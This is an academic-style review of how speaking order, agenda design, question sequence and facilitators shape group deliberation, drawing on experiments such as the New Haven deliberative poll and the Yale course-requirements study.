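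### What "rational" means in these models

Both papers present anchoring as a bias in the structure of deliberation that would occur even if nobody made a mistake. Hartmann and Rafiee Rad call their agents "boundedly" rational, while Rafiee Rad and colleagues later call theirs fully rational, which claims too much. They mean that an agent who moves toward a speaker moves no further than she has to, and they treat her willingness to move at all as neither rational nor irrational. Their account leaves out what a reasonable listener would ask first, which is what the speaker's opinion is based on and how much of it is new to her.

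The first speaker can have too much influence on a group when later speakers treat every announcement as independent evidence. Suppose three jurors start at even odds and each holds one independent clue about a defendant. The first juror's clue makes guilt four times as likely relative to innocence, and the other two clues each halve the odds, so together the clues cancel out (4 × ½ × ½ = 1). The first juror announces odds of 4 to 1 for guilt. The second combines this with her own clue and announces 2 to 1. If the third treats both announcements as independent evidence, she gets ½ × 4 × 2, or 4 to 1 for guilt, because she has counted the first clue twice. If the jurors speak in reverse order and the last one makes the same mistake, the first two announce odds of ½ and ¼, and the last calculates 4 × ½ × ¼, or 2 to 1 for innocence.

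A careful listener avoids this. She knows that the second juror had already heard the first, so she divides the 2 by the 4 to recover the second clue, ½. She ends at even odds in either order. The same is true if the jurors describe their clues to one another. The models therefore establish that people will be anchored if they average stated opinions, but not if they exchange evidence and keep track of where it came from.

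Listeners have more trouble keeping track of the evidence behind earlier opinions when speakers reveal less of it. Suppose six jurors each hold a clue that is right two times in three. They share only their votes, which they announce one at a time, each choosing the verdict she thinks more probable. Four clues point to innocence and two to guilt. If the two jurors with clues of guilt vote first, the third juror's clue of innocence cancels only one of their votes, so she rationally votes guilty too. She would have voted guilty whatever her clue, so the fourth juror learns nothing from her vote and faces the same choice. The same reasoning applies to the rest, and all six vote guilty. If two jurors with clues of innocence had voted first, all six would have voted to acquit.

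This is an information cascade, which Richardson and colleagues (2025) describe as herd behavior by rational agents who decide in sequence. A few opinions that others have passed on can look like a large consensus of independent opinions. In the jury example, nobody reasons badly, yet the verdict depends entirely on who votes first. This happens because votes convey so little information. If the jurors had described their clues, the four clues of innocence would have outweighed the two of guilt in any order.

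Rafiee Rad and colleagues conjecture that anchoring would survive a real exchange of reasons, since the reasons given first might carry more weight than later ones. That is plausible for human listeners, who depart from Bayes' rule in the ways that the belief-adjustment model tries to describe. But anchoring would then depend on how people weigh reasons, and would no longer follow from the structure of the discussion alone. Most discussions are only partly an exchange of reasons, because members also say "I agree with her" without giving any.

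### Experiments on real groups

Hartmann and Rafiee Rad searched the literature intensively and found no established empirical evidence for the effect they modeled, though they found many anecdotes and some hints in research on company boards. The closest experiments concern voting aloud in juries.

The psychologist James Davis and his colleagues studied straw polls, which are unofficial votes that a group takes before its final decision. In *Effects of Straw Polls on Group Decision Making* (1988), they used mock juries whose members were evenly divided between guilty and not guilty, and had them vote one after another. If one side's three jurors in a jury of six vote first, the fourth juror faces three opposing votes, although the jury as a whole is tied. Some jurors in that position abandoned their own verdict and voted with those before them. A second paper, *Some Social Mechanics of Group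 Decision Making* (1989), examined polling sequence together with how opinion was distributed in the group.

When a six-person jury is evenly split, one switched vote in a straw poll matters a great deal because it creates a four-to-two majority, and the larger side usually prevails. AOM Insights' *The Best Way to Take Straw Polls before Group Decisions* cites a finding that two-thirds of juries take an unofficial vote within their first 30 minutes. But a juror who switches in one of these votes has not necessarily changed their mind. Some may be going along in public while they wait for the discussion, and others may have taken the earlier votes as information.

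*Experimental Study of Strategic Voting* compared juries that voted simultaneously with juries that voted in sequence, under both unanimity and majority rule. Behavior differed significantly between the two procedures, and later voters used what they could infer from the earlier votes. The cascade example depends on people doing this, although the participants in this study voted without discussing the case.

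Other researchers have studied the first proposal in an open discussion. Suzanne Weisband (1992) compared groups that met face to face with groups that communicated by computer, and found that later proposals conformed more readily to the first when people met in person. Such discussions resemble ordinary deliberation more than a sequence of votes does, but the results are harder to interpret because the first speaker is not chosen at random and may be the most senior or the best informed.

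The first speaker's proposal may also match the outcome because she holds the most common view. In a group of six split four to two, a first speaker picked at random belongs to the majority two times in three. If the majority always won, the first proposal would match the outcome in 67 percent of groups even if nobody influenced anybody. To show anchoring, an experimenter has to choose who speaks first, or compare groups that voiced the same range of opinions in different orders. Davis and his colleagues could do this because they controlled the polling sequence.

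### Parallel populations

Experimenters can also divide a large group of people into populations that start out alike and see whether they reach the same outcome. The sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts did this with music in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006). More than 14,000 visitors to a website could listen to 48 songs by little-known bands and download the ones they liked. Some visitors saw only the songs. The researchers randomly assigned the rest to eight separate populations, where they also saw how often earlier members of their own population had downloaded each song.

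The download counts made popular songs more popular, and they made it harder to predict which songs those would be. The best songs, as judged by listeners who saw no counts, rarely did badly, and the worst rarely did well. Songs in between could end up almost anywhere. One song that those listeners ranked 26th of 48 came first in one population and 40th in another. Because the experiment assigned people to populations at random, the difference probably came from what the first visitors happened to download.

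Michael Macy and colleagues applied the method to politics in *Opinion Cascades and the Unpredictability of Partisan Polarization* (2019). In two experiments, 4,581 participants gave their views on questions that had not yet become party issues. In some populations, participants could see whether Democrats or Republicans were so far more inclined to agree with a statement. The parties moved much further apart in these populations than in those where people answered independently. But which party took which side depended on chance, so a position that Republicans adopted in one population was just as likely to be the Democrats' position in another.

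Averaging over all the populations would have hidden these opposite swings. Comparing parallel populations provides the clearest evidence that early accidents alone can lead similar groups to different outcomes.

The participants in these experiments did not deliberate, however. They saw counts or party labels but no reasons, and they couldn't question earlier participants. They left after answering, so they never had to reconsider. Little was at stake in the choice of a song, and Macy and colleagues deliberately picked questions on which people had few settled opinions. Citizens who have heard several days of testimony on abortion should be less easily swayed by a running count. The experiments apply more directly to the start of a meeting, when members know little about the subject and look to see what others think, or to a show of hands that a facilitator takes before anyone has made an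 argument.

### Private judgments before discussion

The obvious remedy is to have people record their own opinions before they hear anyone else's. Granovskiy and colleagues (2015) note that this can reduce the risk of a group converging on a wrong answer. They point to the Delphi method, in which a coordinator surveys the members independently before they exchange opinions.

When people settle a question by voting, seeing what others think can help or harm the group, depending on when it happens. According to *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*, several studies have found that groups do better when members can revise their votes after seeing the independent votes of others. The paper argues that seeing others' votes does harm when members have not first cast an independent vote.

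Writing opinions down in advance does not remove the order effect if listeners still adjust after each speaker. Suppose the three committee members write down 0, 50 and 100 and read those numbers out unchanged, while listeners move halfway toward each number as they hear it. The average is then 58 in ascending order and 42 in descending order. In ascending order, C's 100 is no longer diluted by the earlier numbers, but she gains the advantage of speaking last. The order stops mattering only if everyone sees all three numbers before adjusting.

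Rafiee Rad and colleagues doubt that people can wait to hear everyone before revising their views, because social influence often works without our noticing and nobody can keep 99 opinions in mind at once. A list on a screen would solve the memory problem, at least for numbers and votes. The researchers conjecture that, among people who respond as they listen, anchoring weakens the longer they hold off revising their views.

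Dividing participants into subgroups, as deliberative polls do, can also limit the influence of early speakers. Each subgroup is still anchored to its first speaker, but the first speakers will tend to hold different views. If the first speaker in each of sixteen equal groups has half the weight in her group, she has about 3 percent of the weight in the overall average, compared with half in a single meeting of everyone. An assembly that debates in small groups and then hears their reports in a plenary session loses some of this protection, because the order of the reports can also influence participants.

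When a group has to vote aloud, the voting procedure might reduce conformity. Boyer-Kassem and Imbert (2024), in *Group-Decision Making With Balanced Procedures*, propose an oral voting method based on the running count of votes. They claim it almost eliminates cases in which people publicly conform to a view they privately reject. A secret ballot also prevents such conformity in the vote, but it can't restore an argument a member dropped earlier because the first three speakers seemed to have settled the matter.

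## How the order of questions and votes affects the decision

A secret ballot stops members from copying one another's votes, but someone still has to decide which questions go on the ballot and in what order. When there are more than two options, the order of the questions can determine the result even if nobody changes their mind.

### Voting cycles

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cara must choose one transport project for their town by majority vote. Ann prefers the tram, then the bus, then the cycle path. Ben prefers the bus, then the cycle path, then the tram. Cara prefers the cycle path, then the tram, then the bus.

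Ann and Cara prefer the tram to the bus, Ann and Ben prefer the bus to the cycle path, and Ben and Cara prefer the cycle path to the tram. Every option therefore loses to another by two votes to one. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, who wrote about majority voting in 1785. If the three people vote on two options and then put the winner against the third, the result depends on which pair they start with.

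| First vote | Second vote | Winner if everyone votes honestly | Winner if everyone looks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tram or bus | Tram or cycle path | Cycle path | Bus |
| Bus or cycle path | Bus or tram | Tram | Cycle path |
| Cycle path or tram | Cycle path or bus | Bus | Tram |

(The second column assumes honest voting in the first round.)

If everyone votes honestly, the option introduced last always wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can get any project chosen by setting the order of the votes.

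Members can try to protect themselves by thinking ahead to later rounds. In the first schedule, Ann votes for the tram and ends up with the cycle path, her last choice. If she votes for the bus instead, the bus wins the first round and then beats the cycle path, so she gets her second choice. The last column of the table shows the winners when all three members think ahead like this. Each schedule's winner changes, but the three schedules still produce three different winners. The order therefore still matters, although it is harder for the chair to work out which order to use.

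Cycles occur only when people disagree in a particular way. If three people each picked one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, they would form a cycle in 12 of the 216 combinations, or one in 18. Cycles become more likely as the number of options grows. This matters for a body such as an electoral-reform assembly, which has many voting systems to choose from.

### Agendas in a flying club and in the laboratory

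The economist Charles Plott and the lawyer Michael Levine belonged to a large flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to own and what types. Preliminary meetings had reduced hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred, and members held strong, conflicting opinions about those that remained. The club would decide by majority vote at a single meeting. Plott and Levine had their own preferences and an opportunity to shape the agenda, so they worked out a theory of how the sequence of votes would affect the choice. They applied it to the club and then ran several series of laboratory experiments. They first reported the work in Levine and Plott (1975).

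Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, concluded that within some range of circumstances, a person who controls only the agenda can control the group's decision. In their theory, the agenda could steer a group even when its preferences stayed the same. They added that they did not yet know how wide that range of circumstances was or exactly which principles produced the effect.

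An agenda can have this power even without a cycle, because a club with hundreds of options can't vote on every pair. It has to vote on groups of options, for instance by first asking whether to buy any large aircraft. Suppose seven members are choosing between a small, a medium and a large fleet. Three rank the options small, medium, large; two rank them medium, large, small; and two rank them large, medium, small. Medium would beat small by four votes to three and large by five to two, so it has the best claim to be the majority's choice.

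Now suppose the chair first asks whether to buy the medium fleet or one of the others. If members vote for whichever side includes their favorite, medium loses by five to two. Large then beats small by four to three, and the club buys the large fleet, although five of its seven members prefer the medium one. If the chair had first asked whether to buy the large fleet, the members would have rejected it by five to two and then chosen medium.

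The three members who wanted a small fleet made this possible by helping to eliminate medium, which left them with their last choice, large. They would probably have voted to keep medium if they had known that its supporters preferred large to small. Members can learn such preferences by talking to one another. *Communication and Agenda Influence* (1978), a follow-up to the experiments, describes the agenda effect as clearly established in groups whose members could hardly talk to one another. The experiments are therefore weaker evidence about an assembly after several weekends of discussion, though they may apply to a hurried final session in which members vote on dozens of amendments.

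Talking can also create a new advantage for early proposals. *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, by Fischbacher and Schudy, reports on laboratory committees that voted on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. Members traded votes in ways that favored the proposals at the start of the series, whether or not a chair had chosen the order. A member who benefits early can return the favor in later votes, while a member whose proposal comes last has nothing left to offer. Chairs arranged the agenda to suit themselves, but the other members punished them only weakly. Fischbacher and Schudy attribute the weak punishment to the fact that chairs returned favors more often than ordinary members did.

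### Earlier decisions that bind later ones

Assemblies usually decide several connected questions, and the answer to one in March may leave only one possible answer to another in April. In *A Model of Path-Dependence in Decisions over Multiple Propositions* (2002; final version 2004), the political theorist Christian List worked out when the order of such questions affects the decisions.

In List's model, a person or group has an initial disposition on each proposition, which is the verdict they would give if they considered that proposition by itself. They then decide the propositions one at a time. If their earlier decisions logically settle the next proposition, they accept what follows, even against their disposition. Otherwise they follow their disposition. List calls this rule "priority to the past". The rule suits courts that follow precedent and governments that would lose credibility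 by going back on a commitment.

One of his examples, adapted from the philosopher Philip Pettit, is a three-member government that decides by majority vote. The members all agree that the government can afford any two of the three spending increases below without raising taxes, but not all three.

| | More for education | More for health | More for defense | Higher taxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member 1 | yes | yes | no | no |
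| Member 2 | yes | no | yes | no |
| Member 3 | no | yes | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes | no |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each member's are consistent. If the government votes on taxes first, it rules out an increase. It then approves more money for education and health, but has to refuse more for defense, although two of its three members support it. If it votes on taxes last, it has already approved all three spending increases and must raise taxes, which every member opposes. Whichever of the four questions comes last is decided against the majority's view.

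List proved that two orders can lead to opposite decisions on a proposition if and only if one consistent set of the group's dispositions implies the proposition and another consistent set implies its negation. An agenda-setter who wants the proposition to pass can start with the first set. The group accepts each item in it, because none contradicts the others, and the proposition then follows. If the agenda starts with the second set instead, the group rejects the proposition.

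If all the propositions a group is disposed to accept could be true together, no two orders will produce contradictory decisions. One order might still lead the group to accept a proposition that another leaves undecided. To rule that out, the group must already be disposed to accept everything those propositions imply.

The same condition applies to someone thinking alone. List imagines a person who finds it plausible that young people should be free to choose their own plans after school, and that compulsory national service would violate that freedom and so be unjustified. He also finds it plausible that national service reduces youth crime, and that it is justified if it does. He ends up against national service if he starts with freedom and in favor if he starts with crime, though he uses only valid inferences both times. *Framing as Path Dependence* (Gold and List, 2004) uses the model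 to explain framing effects, in which the way a problem is described changes a person's choice.

An individual can keep the order of questions from affecting his decisions by making his views consistent, though this is hard. A group can't always do so, even when every member's views are consistent. List showed that no voting rule can guarantee the same decisions in every order if it allows members any consistent combination of views, gives them equal weight, always decides every proposition, and settles the group's disposition on each proposition from the votes on that proposition alone. Not every group will face this problem on every agenda, but under any such rule some combinations of reasonable opinions will cause it.

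Giving up one of the conditions has drawbacks. Under a unanimity rule, the order no longer matters, but a single member can leave a question undecided. A large enough supermajority requirement prevents contradictory results, but few controversial recommendations would meet it. With five separate propositions, as in the government example counting the agreed link between spending and taxes, a recommendation needs more than four-fifths of the votes, or at least 73 in an assembly of 90.

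Even with a fixed, neutral timetable, members may gain by voting dishonestly. Suppose the government votes on taxes, education, health and defense in that order, and Member 3 cares most about defense. She can vote against more money for health, which she actually supports, so that the health increase fails and the defense increase passes. List proved that under majority voting, a member can't bring the decisions closer to her own views by voting dishonestly if every order would have led to the same decisions.

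How much this applies to real assemblies depends on whether they treat early decisions as binding. An assembly that finds its recommendations in conflict can reopen the earlier ones, and List notes that a group could reverse the rule and give priority to its latest decision. But the order would still matter, because the last question would be favored, and the group would still have to choose which earlier decision to give up. In the government example, the members would do better to compare complete budgets, such as "education and health, no tax rise", than to learn in April that their January decisions had ruled one out. This, however, turns several connected questions into one choice among many options, where cycles can occur.

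### Whether deliberation prevents cycles

In *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003), John Dryzek and Christian List respond to the problem of cycles by arguing that deliberation can reconcile democracy with the results that seem to make majority voting arbitrary. It could do this, for example, by making people's preferences single-peaked. This means the options can be arranged in a line, such as from left to right, so that each person has a favorite and likes the others less the further they are from it in either direction.

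In the transport example, a line running from tram to bus to cycle path fits Ann and Ben but not Cara, who likes both ends better than the middle. Suppose discussion persuades her to judge the projects by cost, and she decides that if the town won't build her cheap cycle path, it should choose the cheaper of the other two. Her ranking becomes cycle path, bus, tram. The bus now beats the tram with the votes of Ben and Cara, and the cycle path with those of Ann and Ben, so it wins in all three voting orders. The economist Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when every voter's ranking fits such a line, the middle voter's favorite can't lose to any other option.

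Real groups are almost never perfectly single-peaked, so researchers measure how close they come. They find the largest subset of participants whose rankings fit a single line and divide its size by the number of participants. Ann, Ben and Cara score 2/3 before Cara changes her mind and 1 afterward. Cycles are less likely when the score is higher, although only a score of 1 rules them out.

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean used this measure on deliberative polls in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (2013). From an earlier manuscript of that work, Farrar and colleagues calculate that the score rose by an average of 0.101 over thirteen issues, which means ten more people in a poll of 100 had rankings that fit the common line. The average rise was 0.134 on the ten issues with low or moderate public prominence, so the other three must have averaged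 about zero. The rise was also smaller where participants had known more about the issue beforehand.

This effect is real but weakest on the prominent questions for which governments might most want an assembly. The public may already have a common line on those questions after years of debate, so a weekend of deliberation would add less.

Farrar and colleagues point out that deliberation may increase agreement on how the options relate to one another along a shared line, yet even reduce agreement on which option is best. They don't count this against deliberation, since a majority vote needs only agreement on how the options relate.

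More importantly, the same options can be lined up in several ways, and the choice of line can decide the winner. Suppose Ann's favorite is the tram, Ben's is the bus and Cara's is the cycle path, and none of them has a firm second choice. If discussion focuses on cost, they line the projects up as tram, bus, cycle path, and the bus wins as the compromise. If it focuses on exhaust fumes, the line runs from bus to tram to cycle path, and the tram wins. Neither line produces a voting cycle, and the order of voting is irrelevant, but the winner depends on which consideration organized the discussion. Farrar and colleagues suggest that participants may reason their way to a natural ordering or work out a shared one together, but may also simply adopt the ordering conventional among political elites. In the simulations of early speakers, too, rankings fitted together best in the runs where the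 first speaker had the most influence, so we can't tell from a rising score whether participants reasoned their way to an ordering or took it from someone else.

Single-peakedness guarantees a win for the majority's choice only when the group votes on the options in pairs, or when members foresee where each vote will lead. The seven flying club members' preferences fit perfectly on a line from small to large, but the majority's choice still lost when the chair asked, "Medium, or one of the others?"

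For connected questions, List describes a different kind of order among the members, which he calls unidimensional alignment. The members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those in favor are on one side and all those against are on the other. With an odd number of members, the majority then agrees with the middle person on everything, so the group is consistent if that person is. The three-member government can't line up this way, because each member is the only opponent of one spending increase and would have to stand at an end of the line, which has only two ends. List thinks that members who come to see their disagreement as a matter of more or less liberal or conservative could approach this alignment. The deliberative polls don't show whether discussion has that effect across issues, because they measured how people ranked the options on one issue at a time.

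### The New Haven experiment

The New Haven poll of March 2002 directly tested how the order of questions affected both opinions and single-peakedness. Eight of its sixteen groups (64 participants) discussed the airport first, and the other eight (68 participants) discussed revenue sharing first. Participants rated and ranked the options on each issue. For the airport, the options were to maintain, expand or end its commercial passenger service. For revenue from new businesses, they were local control, a voluntary agreement between towns, state incentives for sharing and compulsory sharing.

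Farrar and colleagues combined the ratings into three indices running from −1 to 1. The first is higher when people prefer expanding the air service to ending it. The second is higher when people prefer voluntary or state-encouraged sharing to local control, and the third is higher when they prefer it to compulsory sharing.

| Index and order of discussion | Before | After first session | End |
|---|---|---|---|
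| Expanding over ending air service: airport first | .500 | .332 | .336 |
| Expanding over ending air service: revenue first | .577 | .493 | .526 |
| Sharing over local control: airport first | −.074 | −.086 | .232 |
| Sharing over local control: revenue first | −.153 | .160 | .250 |
| Sharing over compulsory sharing: airport first | .172 | .211 | .432 |
| Sharing over compulsory sharing: revenue first | .160 | .244 | .342 |

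Opinions on revenue sharing shifted mainly when a group discussed the subject, but opinions on the airport did not. By the second questionnaire, support for expansion had fallen both in the groups that had discussed the airport and in those that had not, and the difference between them could easily be chance. Neither set of groups changed much afterward. Farrar and colleagues think that most of the change came from reading the briefing materials and talking to family and friends before the weekend. People also had less to learn about the airport than about revenue sharing. J-PAL notes that the region's main newspaper had run 74 articles on the airport in the preceding year and had mentioned revenue sharing seven times.

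Preferences on revenue sharing also became much more orderly. Over the first session, the single-peakedness score rose from .47 to .78 in the groups that discussed the issue first, and from .56 to .63 in the others. By the end, the others had reached .84, while the revenue-first groups had slipped to .76. For the airport, the score for all participants rose only from .77 to .81. With three options, the score is always at least .67, because at least one option is the last choice of no more than a third of the participants and can be put in the middle of the line.

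If the New Haven participants had chosen a revenue policy by majority vote, the order of discussion would not have changed the result. In both halves, state incentives would have beaten every other option at the start, and a voluntary agreement would have done so at the end. Each half switched during the part of the weekend when it discussed revenue policy. Airport expansion remained the winner throughout among the participants as a whole.

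The averages are less conclusive. Farrar and colleagues don't report a test of whether the two halves differed at the end, but their figures are enough for a rough one. The table below compares how far each half moved over the whole weekend, because the halves didn't start in exactly the same place. The standard error combines the ones reported for each half.

| Index | Average movement, all participants | Difference in movement between halves | Standard error of the difference |
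|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding over ending air service | −.106 | .113 | .106 |
| Sharing over local control | .356 | .096 | .090 |
| Sharing over compulsory sharing | .220 | .078 | .065 |

None of the differences is as large as two standard errors, so all three could be chance, though none is close to zero. The 95 percent range for the second index is about −.08 to .27, so the order effect could be zero or about three-quarters as large as the entire average movement. For the airport, the range extends to about three times the average movement. A poll of 132 people could therefore have missed an order effect large enough to matter in practice. Halving these standard errors would take four times as many participants.

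Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because they are calculated as if members of the same group changed their opinions independently. If opinion changes within groups of about eight had a correlation of only 0.1, the true standard errors would be almost a third larger.

The clearest sign of a lasting difference is in what people learned. Participants who discussed revenue sharing first went from answering 24 percent of the factual questions about it correctly to 67 percent by the end, while those who discussed it second went from 27 to 52 percent. The result is fragile because there were only two questions, but it suggests that people may learn more about a subject when they discuss it in the morning. If so, an organizer who puts a complicated issue late in the day might influence opinions by limiting how much people learn about it, even if every group receives the same materials.

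New Haven was also a weak test of the effect of question order. The airport and revenue sharing had little to do with each other, and participants answered privately without taking binding votes, so no early decision could restrict a later one. A test of the mechanisms described by List and by Plott and Levine would need to split an assembly into groups that vote on the same connected questions in different orders, then compare their recommendations.

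## What facilitators and briefing materials can change

Organizers usually settle on a facilitator and briefing materials before participants arrive. In the notation of the first section, the facilitator is m, and the briefing materials and witnesses supply much of R, the reasons available to the group. Changing either m or R could change the endpoint, even if the organizers prefer no particular result.

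### What a facilitator controls

Facilitators, whom deliberative polls call moderators, choose who speaks. In the three-person committee that had to fund a park, a facilitator who knew the members' views could have produced an average of either 31 or 69 percent by choosing the speaking order. Facilitators also decide when to close a topic. The belief-adjustment model usually predicts that the latest argument counts for most. If it does, a listener's leaning may depend on who spoke last before the facilitator moved on.

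When facilitators summarize a discussion, they tell members what the group has settled. Anicker (2023), in *Deliberative Procedures as Social Technology*, draws on the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, who argued that every contribution becomes part of a procedure's history. People can reinterpret it a little later, but they can't take it back, and it narrows how they understand whatever is still open. If a facilitator sums up an hour of talk about a bus line as a worry about cost, the group will probably discuss cost next. Reframing works similarly, as when a resident complains about noise, the facilitator restates this as a question about compensation, and the group starts talking about money.

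A facilitator can also voice an opinion. Organizers of deliberative polls and citizens' juries tell facilitators not to, but facilitators often do in participatory budgeting, where residents help decide how to spend public money. In *Who Moderates the Moderators?*, Spada and Vreeland (2013) report that one of them attended weekly budget meetings in Porto Alegre, Brazil, and saw facilitators interrupt, shout and warn that critics of the city government would get no money for their projects.

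### An experiment with opinionated facilitators

Spada and Vreeland tested a much milder form of influence. In the fall of 2007, the 107 students in an introductory politics course at Yale voted on their course requirements, and the results bound the whole class. They first chose between three short papers and one short paper plus a long one. They then chose between a cumulative final exam and a midterm followed by a non-cumulative final. They did not know they were in a study.

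The researchers divided the class into 24 groups of four to six students, each with a graduate student as facilitator. Every group discussed one question for 15 minutes, voted by secret ballot, and then did the same with the other question. The facilitators followed randomly assigned scripts. Some stayed neutral, while others read out three short arguments for one option, at the start, halfway through and just before the vote, and nodded or shook their heads while students spoke. They could do nothing else, and some said the script made them feel paralyzed.

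Most students already preferred the short papers and the midterm. The table shows how many supported the less popular option on each question, with the few indifferent students counted as non-supporters.

| Facilitator | Long paper: before | Long paper: vote | Cumulative exam: before | Cumulative exam: vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 8 of 41 | 7 of 41 | 5 of 49 | 3 of 49 |
| Argued for it | 4 of 32 | 12 of 32 | 1 of 27 | 5 of 27 |
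| Argued against it | 4 of 34 | 1 of 34 | 4 of 31 | 0 of 31 |

When facilitators argued for the long paper, support for it tripled to 37.5 percent, compared with 17 percent under neutral facilitators. When they argued against it, support fell to 3 percent, though it was already low. The class as a whole still chose the short papers by a wide margin. In a closely divided assembly, a much smaller effect would be enough to reverse the recommendation.

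The estimates are rough. For the 20.5-point effect of arguing for the long paper, Spada and Vreeland give a 95 percent range from just above zero to 41 points. They did not adjust for the grouping of students because they had formed the groups at random. But members of a group influence one another, as in New Haven, and a correlation of only 0.1 between their votes would widen the range to about −3 to 44. The result is firmer after controlling for what each student wanted beforehand. The estimate is then 23 points, which is 3.4 times its standard error, and still about 2.9 times after adjusting for the same correlation.

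It is harder to say why the students changed their minds. Facilitators who favored the long paper pointed out that the professor would accept the short paper as a draft for it, so students would need ideas for only one paper. Neutral facilitators didn't mention this, though it is a good reason to choose the long paper. Spada and Vreeland note that the professor had already given everyone the information in class, and that their design can't separate the effect of the endorsement from that of the argument. If students responded to the argument rather than the endorsement, they changed their minds because someone reminded them of something relevant, and the experiment shows an effect of R more than of m. Spada and Vreeland also describe a later laboratory experiment by Park in which facilitators with more apparent expertise had more influence, so the source of an argument probably matters too.

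A speaking rule that favored neither option affected the vote on the paper. In randomly chosen groups, nobody could speak twice until everyone had had a chance to speak once. Support for the long paper was about 17 points higher in these groups, apart from any effect of the facilitator's opinion. The rule may have encouraged students in the minority to defend their view. It had no detectable effect on the exam vote, perhaps because so few students wanted the cumulative exam.

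### Whether trained facilitators have the same effect

The Yale experiment measured what happens when facilitators break the rule of neutrality that professionals try to follow. Spada and Vreeland suspect that their figures understate the influence of partisan facilitators in community meetings, who can say what they like and often have some power over the participants. The figures are more likely to overstate the influence of a trained facilitator with no stake in the outcome. The students also voted minutes after hearing the last argument, whereas members of a citizens' assembly have weeks to reconsider.

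Spada and Vreeland report that Humphreys, Masters and Sandbu (2006) studied public meetings on national economic priorities in São Tomé and Príncipe, where facilitators worked without a script. The organizers drew the facilitators at random from civic leaders and public officials, and assigned some to more than one group. Differences between facilitators accounted for over a third of the variation in outcomes, and opinions moved toward the facilitator's own. The researchers did not record the facilitators' preferences until a week after the meetings, so the groups could have influenced them. Humphreys and his colleagues thought this unlikely, because the facilitators would have had to be both highly influential and easily swayed.

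In a 2009 study, by contrast, Farrar and others found no robust difference in participants' policy views between groups with active facilitators and groups with passive ones, but none of those facilitators voiced an opinion. A facilitator's apparent opinion may therefore matter more than how often she intervenes. We don't yet know whether a professional facilitator reveals her opinion by nodding, because the Yale facilitators always combined their nods with arguments.

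Spada and Vreeland suggest warning participants that a facilitator may influence them, pairing facilitators with opposite views, or assigning facilitators to groups at random. Random assignment protects the overall average better than it protects any one group. If half the Yale students had been given a facilitator who argued for the long paper and the other half one who argued against it, average support would have been about 20 percent, close to the 17 percent under neutral facilitators. But the two halves would still have ended up about 35 points apart. Random assignment also helps little if all the facilitators lean the same way, as they might if organizers recruited them from charities that work on the issue.

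### Rules that pull toward the middle

Laboratory groups of like-minded people tend to become more extreme after discussion, but participants in deliberative polls generally do not. Spada and Vreeland suggest that facilitators may explain part of the difference. Many are trained in conflict resolution and want participants to have a pleasant time, so they may steer a group away from extremes without meaning to.

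Lindell, Strandberg and colleagues (2018), in *Samtal om svenskan*, tested this in Finland, where Finnish-speaking pupils have to learn Swedish, the country's other national language. In 2014 they placed 187 Finnish speakers in groups whose members were either all critical or all supportive of the position of Swedish. Some groups, chosen at random, had discussion rules and an active facilitator, while the others had no rules and a passive facilitator. Each group talked for two hours. The figures below are average attitudes on a scale from 0 to 14, with higher numbers more favorable to Swedish.

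| Group | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Critics, with rules and active facilitator | 4.15 | 4.47 |
| Critics, without | 4.15 | 3.90 |
| Supporters, with rules and active facilitator | 10.24 | 10.21 |
| Supporters, without | 10.18 | 10.55 |

In both conditions, the two camps started about 6 points apart. They finished 5.7 points apart with rules and an active facilitator, and almost 6.7 points apart without them. These shifts are small for a 14-point scale. The statistical tests were also one-sided, meaning they could detect only differences in the predicted direction. With two-sided tests, the comparison within each camp would not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the comparison combining both camps still would.

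Strandberg, Himmelroos and Grönlund (2019), in *Do discussions in like-minded groups necessarily lead to more extreme opinions?*, reach the same conclusion, apparently from the same experiment, so their paper adds little independent support. Because the experiment always combined the rules with an active facilitator, it can't show which of the two mattered.

The Finnish facilitators took neither side. But Lindell and colleagues describe a facilitator's job in a like-minded group as getting people to examine their own arguments critically and remember that others may reasonably disagree. This challenges whatever the group already believes. It helps a group that has overlooked good objections, but it could also make a group doubt a conclusion it had good reasons for. A facilitator can therefore be neutral between two sides and still affect how far a group moves toward either one.

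Facilitators may also reduce how much participants argue. Anicker examined EuroPolis, a 2009 deliberative poll in which 348 people from across the European Union discussed immigration and climate change. Bächtiger and Gerber had studied four of its 25 groups, choosing groups whose members held different views. Most contributions neither agreed nor disagreed with the one before, and people rarely argued a point for more than a few turns.

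Anicker thinks the facilitator's role helps explain this. In ordinary conversation, someone who hears a claim says whether she agrees. A facilitator can't do that without taking sides, so she can more easily treat the claim as a personal opinion that deserves respect. Participants tend to address her rather than one another, so the claim often goes unchallenged. Anicker had no groups without facilitators for comparison, and strangers who talk through interpreters have other reasons to be polite. If he is right, though, small-group discussion tests arguments less than its supporters hope, and participants have to rely more on the briefing materials and expert panels.

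### Automated facilitators and AI mediators

Software can take over some of a facilitator's work. On a platform developed at Stanford, participants wait in a queue to speak for up to 45 seconds at a time. The software prompts those who have been silent and intervenes when someone is uncivil. Before a group moves on, its members vote on whether they have covered the arguments for and against a proposal, so the facilitator no longer decides alone when to close a topic.

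Automating facilitation removes the differences between facilitators, but it doesn't make the shared procedure neutral. If human facilitators lean in different directions, their effects partly cancel in the average, whereas a slant in the software would push every group the same way. The groups would then end up closer together, and an observer might take this as a sign that they had all followed the same reasons.

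Lindell, Fishkin and colleagues (*Good deliberation regardless of mode?*) randomly assigned 671 Finns to discuss citizens' initiatives on drug policy and fuel prices face to face with a human facilitator, online with a human facilitator, or online with an automated one. They predicted that opinions would change in the same way in all three settings, but their abstract doesn't report results.

Even if the study found no difference between settings, there could still be a modest one. Suppose each setting had a third of the participants, in groups of ten, and changes of opinion within a group had a correlation of 0.1. The standard error of the difference between two settings would be about 0.13 times the standard deviation of individual changes, and the study could easily miss a difference of up to twice that size.

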